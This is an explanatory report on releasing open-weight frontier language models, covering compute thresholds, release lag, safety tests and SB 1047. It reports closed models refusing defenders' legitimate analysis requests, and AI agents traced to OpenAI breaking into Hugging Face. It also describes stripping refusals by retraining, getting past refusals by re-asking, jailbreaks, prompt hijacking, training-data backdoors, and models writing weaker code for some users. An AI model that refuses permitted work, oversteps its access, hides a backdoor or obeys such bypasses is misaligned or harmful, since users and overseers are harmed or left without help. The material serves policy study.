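# Rules, computing power and the release of open-weight frontier language models

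## What an open-weight frontier model is and what decides when it is released

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or alter it with further training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights online for the public to download. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

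OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed. Hedlin points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. They include Z.ai's GLM models, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Governments in the United States, the European Union and China have written or proposed rules that could change when such models are released. A model is at frontier scale if it is close to the most capable of its time in training compute or ability. Dates and motives both help explain whether the rules delay open-weight models at this scale and what brings such models out sooner.

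Open-weight models differ from open-source software, which comes with what a programmer needs to rebuild it. Developers of most Chinese open-weight models keep the training data, the tools that prepared the data and the training code private, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A downloader can therefore use and change the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. Licences also vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes the weights of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as unrestricted, those of Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted in use, and those of Meta's OPT-175B, from 2022, as non-commercial. The model files work just as well for people who ignore these terms.

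A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can still do after launch: watch for misuse, ban users, withdraw the model, and repair its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harm) as people find ways around them. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. The weights keep the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has them can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the hacking tasks AISI's testers gave it, and they got past the refusals simply by asking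 again.

The publication date of an open-weight model matters more than the launch date of a closed service. A regulator can order a closed service to shut down when a problem comes to light, but a rule on open weights has to take effect before they are uploaded. After that, the regulator can still restrict hosting companies and users, but can't recall the copies already on private machines.

### From chips to download

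A developer first buys or rents chips, then trains the model in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems, use tools and refuse certain requests. Post-training alone can produce a new release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

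After that, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, has its lawyers check what the law requires, and uploads the weights. The upload can come well after the model's public debut. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, with the weights to follow at the end of the month, and AISI planned to test the model on the same terms as rival models only once the weights were out. A government test on that schedule cannot delay the release, because the weights are already public.

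Different kinds of rule act at different steps.

| Step | Rules that act there | How they could move the date |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips | Limits on chip exports and on renting computing power | Training starts later, or the developer trains a smaller model |
| Training | Compute thresholds, which attach duties to models above a given amount of training compute | The developer spends time on compliance, or keeps the training run under the line |
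| Further training | Requirements for safeguards; restrictions on distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) | The model needs more work before it is fit to publish |
| Safety tests | Pre-release testing by the developer or a government body | Publication waits for results |
| Legal clearance | Export licences, documentation duties, liability | Publication waits for approval, or leaves out a region |
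| Publication | Bans or conditions on publishing weights | The developer keeps the weights to itself |

Public money and donated computing power also act at the first step, in the opposite direction.

An obstacle delays a model's release only if everything else is ready. Two weeks of testing cause no delay if engineers are still tuning the model during those weeks. A chip shortage may delay a release by half a year and leave little public evidence, because companies seldom announce models that they could not train. Delays are therefore easiest to detect when a rule applies late, to a finished model with a promised release date, but such rules do not necessarily have the largest effect.

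### Counting training compute

Rules aimed at the largest models usually measure size by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while several American rules and a Chinese draft use 10^26.

Outsiders rarely see a developer's own count, so they estimate it:

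C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters (those used to process each token) and D the number of training tokens. The six is approximately the number of operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Epoch AI uses the same factor to estimate the training compute of a DeepSeek model at 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

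Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes 6 × 49 billion, or about 2.94 × 10^11, FLOP per token. The model therefore passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens and reaches 10^26 FLOP at about 340 trillion.

The lower figure, 10^25 FLOP, is within ordinary reach. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, in its July 2025 version, took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. With 22 billion active parameters, the formula implies about 36 trillion tokens of training text. The same table lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, at 9.7 × 10^24, which is three per cent below the European line and well within the error of any such estimate. To reach the higher figure, 10^26, a developer that stayed at 49 billion active parameters would need more than nine times the text that Alibaba appears to have used. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the Chinese models with the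 most training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and as of 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed 10^26.

Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture of experts. In this design, many of the model's layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. All the weights take up memory and can store what the model has learned, but only the active ones add to the arithmetic. If every parameter had been active for every token, the same training would have taken nearly eleven times as much computation, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the model far above the European threshold instead of at half of it.

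Developers short of chips have good reason to build this way, and ChinaTalk argues that counting FLOP therefore makes Chinese models look weaker than they are. (China's own draft adds a second threshold, at two trillion total parameters.) Benchmark scores support ChinaTalk's argument. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, which combines results from many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about eleven times that, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Some of the difference in compute must come from five more months of progress in methods. Still, a compute threshold can miss an open-weight model that performs close to a closed model far above the threshold.

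The formula also ignores the extra arithmetic that long texts require, and if D covers only the first stage of training, it ignores any further training. In that case, it would give GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same number.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The release lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It is a rough yardstick for any delay a rule might cause, and its length depends a good deal on how it is measured.

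Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the index and looked for the latest date at which the best model in existence was not significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least five per cent of the resamples. This test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher.

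The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI says the true gap may be wider because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers cannot practise on, and because closed labs do not always release their best models.

AISI tested only hacking ability. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested models on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a Claude model five months older. One of the simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that would take a human expert some 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven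 months, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against applying any of these findings to other abilities.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, also compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking and found them similar. Across all its tests, though, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is an overall lag of about six months.

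These figures are not enough to show that the gap is steadily narrowing. AISI said in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. British and American testers later examined Kimi K3 together and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different set of tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap also differs by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at reasoning about the assembly of IKEA furniture, while PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark of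 financial research.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler method. It counts back from the day each major open-weight model's weights came out to the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model when it came out that December, was 175 days behind.

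Raschka and Epoch AI disagree partly because they measure lag differently. Raschka measures it at release, when it is lowest, while Epoch AI averages it over the whole cycle from one leading open-weight model to the next. After release, a model's lag behind the closed model it matched grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December.

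Suppose a developer finishes a model 8 points behind the closed frontier, the average gap for early 2026, and a rule then delays the release of its weights by six months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise another 7 points during the delay, and the model would be 15 points behind when released. Those 7 points are a little less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Epoch AI has also published a slightly faster rate, 15 points a year since April 2024, at which the delay would add 7.5 points to the gap.

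This assumes that the developer does no further work on the finished model. In practice it would probably keep training it, and the version it eventually released would be better than the one it held back. The calculation also covers only one developer. If Moonshot waits six months and DeepSeek does not, the public still gets a strong open-weight model, and the average lag may hardly change. The choice of statistical test alone shifts Epoch AI's estimate by two months, so a delay of a few weeks would not be detectable in it. Evidence for delays that short has to come from individual releases.

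### What can happen to a release, and why

A rule can change a release in five ways: the weights may come out earlier, later, in reduced form, only in some regions, or not at all.

China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk sees this as a reason for companies to release large models quickly, before the rules become final. A model released in reduced form may be smaller than the developer's best, trained without certain dangerous material, or kept just under a threshold. A regional limit is usually stated in the licence or on the download page, and because copies can spread across borders, it restrains businesses with lawyers more than individuals. During a delay, outsiders can't tell whether a model will be released later or not at all, and a company can let the delay become permanent without announcing a decision.

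Identifying each outcome requires comparing what the developer did with what it would have done without the rule, which nobody observes. The best substitute is a promised release date, but developers also miss dates for ordinary technical reasons.

Money is the more serious complication. According to ChinaTalk, publishing weights has brought Chinese companies trust, users and a name abroad, but has reduced their revenue. Hedlin cites reports that some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital because investors think less of a business that gives away its main product. An unknown company gains a lot from the free publicity, but once it has grown and has a large bill for chips, it may prefer to sell access. If it stops publishing weights around the time a testing requirement takes effect, the reason could be the requirement, the need for revenue, or both.

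The company's own account of its decision is of limited use, because a firm lobbying against a rule benefits from blaming the rule, and a firm that wants to charge for access looks better if it talks about safety. The averages don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four in May 2026, while governments were writing rules. But the earlier figure averages almost three years of releases and the later one five months, so the change may only reflect which models happened to come out in the spring.

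Comparisons that hold some of the other motives constant give better evidence. If a company set a release date before anyone proposed the rule, then missed it and spent the delay on work the rule required, the rule is a likely cause. One can also compare the release with that of a competitor the rule doesn't cover, or with the same company's smaller models that fall below the threshold. Differences between regions are especially informative because the model, the company and the month are the same, although demand and legal risk can still differ. If a company releases the weights within weeks of a rule's repeal and its finances have not changed, the rule probably delayed the release.

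## The dispute over publishing model weights

A rule that delays the release of a model's weights keeps a useful tool from some people and protects others from its misuse. Researchers and companies have argued since at least 2023 about which effect is larger. They had little to measure at first, but in 2026 several organisations tested how much open-weight models will help attackers and how much defensive work closed models refuse to do.

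### The case for publication

Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, because a closed service returns only answers. They also need the model to stay the same. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. The filters on closed services also prevent some studies, such as simulations of human behaviour that include abusive speech. Weights alone are not enough for some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, which also requires the training data.

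Businesses care more about price. Any firm with servers can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours publication, gives price as the main reason for the success of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 per cent of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at their peaks in 2025. But Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to do little to weaken the few suppliers that dominate the chip market.

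An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records or trade secrets to another company, or depend on that company's rules. In July 2026, AI agents later traced to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. When its staff asked leading closed models for help in analysing the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, from August 2026. A single incident can't support a claim that large, but it does show that safeguards unable to tell defenders from attackers can block defenders when they need help.

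Holding a model's weights also does not make a user fully independent of the supplier that trained it. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 doctored documents in the training data planted a hidden weakness in a model, and a user who has only the weights may never find such a weakness. The institute knows of no public evidence that the Chinese state has put one into a Chinese model, but the consulting firm Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the American government. This is why the Manhattan Institute and Hedlin want more American open-weight models specifically.

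### The case against

Opponents object that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of it, and that others can then easily remove its safeguards. Developers of ordinary software also give up control when they publish their code, yet publication has made much of it safer. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to expect highly capable models to be different. When many people read a program's code, they find faults, and someone can usually write a fix. Faults in a language model take long and costly research to understand, and often have no simple fix. If the developer releases a better version, nobody can make holders of the old one install it, and malicious users have good reason not to. Publication also lets attackers study the model closely for weaknesses and train it further in skills its developer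 never intended.

The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He considers Delangue's claim about defence overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Anthropic used to complain mainly that open-weight developers took its intellectual property, but it now names safety as its main worry about them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August 2026 about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art.

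All these companies have a financial stake in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose customers to cheaper open ones, while Hugging Face's business depends on people having models to share. This is a reason to judge their claims by the evidence rather than by who makes them.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about which models are dangerous enough to hold back and for how long. Seger and colleagues say that publishing AI models has so far done more good than harm. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish capable models on a regular schedule, but only after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

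### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open-weight model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on the internet.

Their test has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how much of it exists without open models and what defences people already have. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the threat, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added threat, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six were incomplete. They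 noted that the studies might still be right, but did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to two threats themselves, and their opposite results show that it does not automatically favour publication. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long used tools that bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case where attackers had successfully used an open model for this purpose, and defenders could run the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Users could tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and its use had already harmed people.

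The February 2024 verdict that open weights posed a low risk for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. By July 2026, AISI was finding open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, and closed models had improved enormously. The method behind the verdict is still sound, but it needs to be applied again to current models.

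*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what already exists. It adds that a comparison on release day is not enough, because users train the model further afterwards.

Whether a release appears to add risk can also depend on which models it is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and rates its effect on biological, chemical, hacking and loss-of-control risks as "Limited". This comparison is a sensible way to find out whether one more release matters, but it can't show whether the whole series of releases has made attacks easier, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row were each 3 per cent more useful to an attacker than the one before, each could count as a small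 addition, but the last would be about a third more useful than the model that preceded the first.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test has other limits. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing, so it is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It also covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### Staged release

Seger and colleagues concluded that some models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They proposed staged release, in which a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. Researchers and auditors might get deeper access than the public through a controlled interface. The developer could publish the weights once safeguards improve or society can cope better with misuse.

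The proposal rests on the predictions that models would soon become capable of extreme harm and that developers could deliver most of the benefits of publishing weights by other means.

The case for restricting access to models that are good at hacking has gained support, including from a developer that publishes weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It worked with vetted security partners during those two weeks, then published the weights under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, with no end date for the requirement.

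The second prediction has been less accurate. Hugging Face needed help during an attack and could not get it from the closed models, although controlled access was meant to cover this sort of need. Advance registration might have solved the problem, but only for organisations that expected to need help. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* keeps the core of the proposal but replaces the choice between open and closed with tiers of access, assigned to each model on the basis of a risk assessment.

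### Tests of Chinese models

In 2026, SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as an attacker could. It first gave the model 30 single requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and kept the most effective one. The model still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

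CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks, with up to 300 turns each, in which it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model never refused. SaferAI's result therefore holds for work that looks like a security researcher's ordinary job, but the model does resist openly criminal requests. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

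CAISI did not test versions with the safeguards removed, so its refusal figures indicate only how much effort an attacker would need to misuse a model through prompts.

A low refusal rate matters only if the model can carry out the requests it accepts. CAISI measured this ability on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model's score depends on how far it progresses from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program.

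| Model | ExploitBench score, per cent |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 |

On these numbers, GLM-5.2 is well behind the three American models. But CAISI tested those models with their providers' safeguards switched off, to find the most they could do, and the public can't switch them off. Marginal risk depends on how GLM-5.2 compares with what an attacker can get out of a closed model as sold, with its safeguards on.

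*CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026, divides security tasks into safe and risky ones and counts how many each model completes. With the dividing line at one setting, three open-weight models completed between 59.3 and 63.6 per cent of the risky tasks. Five of the seven closed models completed none, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 21.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra 41.4 per cent. So an attacker gets more from the open-weight models, even though the best closed models have greater underlying ability. The result for GPT-5.6 Terra also shows that closed access does not guarantee protection. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although their developers can at least fix these flaws.

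The same three open-weight models also did best on the safe requests, completing between 61.9 and 68.2 per cent of them. The five strict closed models refused every request to build a demonstration of a flaw, including those the benchmark classed as safe. Of the 587 safe requests, they could score only on the 430 that asked for analysis. These results support Delangue's complaint about closed models as much as Papadatos's complaint about open ones.

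*CyberDualEval* also found that of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5 per cent) came from the provider's content filters or an automatic switch to another model, and only 28 from the models themselves. The filters run on the provider's servers and are not part of the weights, so a closed model would lose nearly all of this protection if its developer published them. The figure probably overstates the loss, because the model might have refused some of the requests that a filter blocked first. Even so, much of the measured safety gap between open and closed models comes from safeguards in the provider's service, so better training by Z.ai would not close all of it.

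Training still makes a difference. The Manhattan Institute reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. DeepSeek's models were also easy to hijack, meaning that hostile instructions hidden in an email or document could make an agent act against its user. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A year later, none of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. This kind of safeguard survives publication better than refusals do because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it.

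Laboratory tests can't establish whether attackers use these models. Ding and Anderson reported in *Business Standard* in November 2026 that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike made the finding public in October. It is direct evidence that criminals misuse open-weight models. However, the number of countries does not measure marginal risk, which depends on what the model contributed, whether the hackers could have managed with older tools or a closed model, and whether they ran the weights themselves or used DeepSeek's own service. If they used the service, publishing the weights made no difference to those attacks.

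### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

People can strip out a model's refusals and get the knowledge they withheld, because it is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving that knowledge out from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which the researchers had removed material related to biological threats.

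A program first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list the researchers had drawn from papers on the subject. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, 8.4 per cent of the main training set. The milder version, used for the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small language model and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than one per cent of the computation used for training.

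O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on a public set of biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. When the models could not compare possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

More importantly, the filtered models resisted acquiring the missing knowledge even when the researchers trained them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid the best of the earlier methods. This matters for open-weight models because many honest users adapt them to their own work.

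The filtered models could still use information supplied to them. When given the summary of a scientific paper, they answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could look it up too, so the model would add less. Combining the filter with one of the earlier methods made the models worse at using supplied text, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text used together.

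They are also cautious about the 10,000 steps, since someone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training material is harder to get. The creators of the biology test and similar ones spent over $200,000 on their questions and documents. The models were also small, with the formula 6ND giving about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each, roughly 1/400 of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remains.

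A requirement to filter training text could delay a model's release by a few days if the developer plans for it before training. If the developer finds a problem in a finished model, the delay could be months, because the model has already learned from the unfiltered text and the developer would have to repeat the training.

Filtering is much less certain to work for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other teams had found that models trained on data with toxic text removed sometimes resisted attacks less well. Hacking involves some precise facts, but much of it is programming work, which means reading code, noticing a mistake and working out its consequences. Programming appears throughout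 the training data, and customers pay for models that can do it. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would spoil the product, while one that removed only articles about known attacks would leave much of the skill in place.

Chinese developers have begun reducing their models' hacking functions before release. Tencent did so with Hy4, released in November 2026, Ding and Anderson report, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model was still only 64 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's general measure, so the cuts can't have reduced its overall ability much. Such cuts help against a determined attacker only if further training cannot easily restore what the developers removed. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material from training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says that no current method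 eliminates the risk.

### The value of delay

Delaying the release of a model's weights may help even if safeguards don't last and everybody knows the weights will come out eventually. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that there are "adaptation buffers", because a dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and reaches everyone later. In the meantime, defenders can use the ability themselves, fix the weaknesses it exposes and prepare for its spread.

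The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do with the time. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai used its two weeks to carry out security reviews and alert organisations to weaknesses in their systems. Two weeks can be enough for a software company to write a fix, but it helps less for the hospital in Papadatos's example, which may install the fix months later. Anthropic has given defenders more time by keeping Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and offering it to selected organisations for defensive work. If nobody contacts the owners of vulnerable systems during a delay, users lose just as much by waiting, and the benefit is much smaller.

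Hedlin objects that a restriction in one country sends users to models from another. He argues that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread further and the risks would grow. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models already made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models.

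The objection is right about many releases, but not all. A delay protects defenders until it ends or until someone else publishes an equal model, whichever comes first. Suppose a developer finishes the best open-weight model in the world and holds it back for six months, and a competitor abroad publishes an equal one after six weeks. Defenders gain six weeks, but for the remaining four and a half months the delay protects nobody and the developer loses its users. If an equal model is already available when the delay starts, defenders gain nothing.

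By this reasoning, holding back Amazon's Ergo in December 2026 would have gained little time, since anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored closer to the best closed models. Hacking could be an exception, because Moonshot's cuts make a general score a poor guide to that ability. Delays at the Chinese companies that lead the field would gain more time. Hedlin concludes from the same situation that the United States should develop leading open-weight models of its own, partly because two countries with comparable models could more easily agree on common safety standards, and partly so that it can develop lasting safeguards and share them with China.

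His objection is also weaker if China holds back as well. Alibaba presented its latest Qwen model in 2026 without publishing the weights. In November of that year, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Ding and Anderson connect the new caution to a Chinese government proposal on exports. But several companies in China can train models of similar ability, and all of them would have to hold back.

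## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

A law can hold competing developers to the same standard, and California nearly enacted one in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing the largest models if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require more disclosure but don't forbid the release of dangerous models.

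### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Because both conditions had to hold, cheaper computing would have exempted some models. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million one year and the price then halved, a developer could have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without the bill covering it. Starting in 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation.

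The duties began before training. The developer had to guard the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The protocol had to explain how those tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as further training or the removal of safeguards.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such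 a harm.

The developer made that judgement itself, without an official's approval. It had to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. Any delay to a release would therefore have come from the tests, work on safeguards, or lawyers unsure whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum rose to 30 per cent for later violations. For any model the bill covered, the maximum was more than $10 million for a first violation and more than $30 million for later ones. Courts could also award damages or issue an injunction. The attorney general had to show a violation, not just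 harm, and a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models.

### Models that other people had altered

SB 1047 also set out who was responsible for a model after someone else fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data). Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. A model fine-tuned with less computing power could count as a derivative of the original. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. The original developer's duties extended to derivatives.

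If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost $30 million. At that price, the original developer kept some responsibility for versions of its model on which others had spent between $10 million and $30 million.

The bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy retrained for a few thousand dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although cheap retraining is the usual way to remove a model's refusals. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a cautious developer could not have relied on it, because the safety protocol still had to address all fine-tuning and the ban on release also applied if the original model would "materially enable" a critical harm. A court could have found that the original weights enabled any harm the cheaply retrained copy caused.

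### The case that it would stop open releases

Meta opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. They warned that it would discourage developers from publishing weights.

The simplest objection was that a developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but not a copy on someone else's machine. If the bill's shutdown requirement applied to every copy, it would have effectively banned developers from publishing the weights of any covered model.

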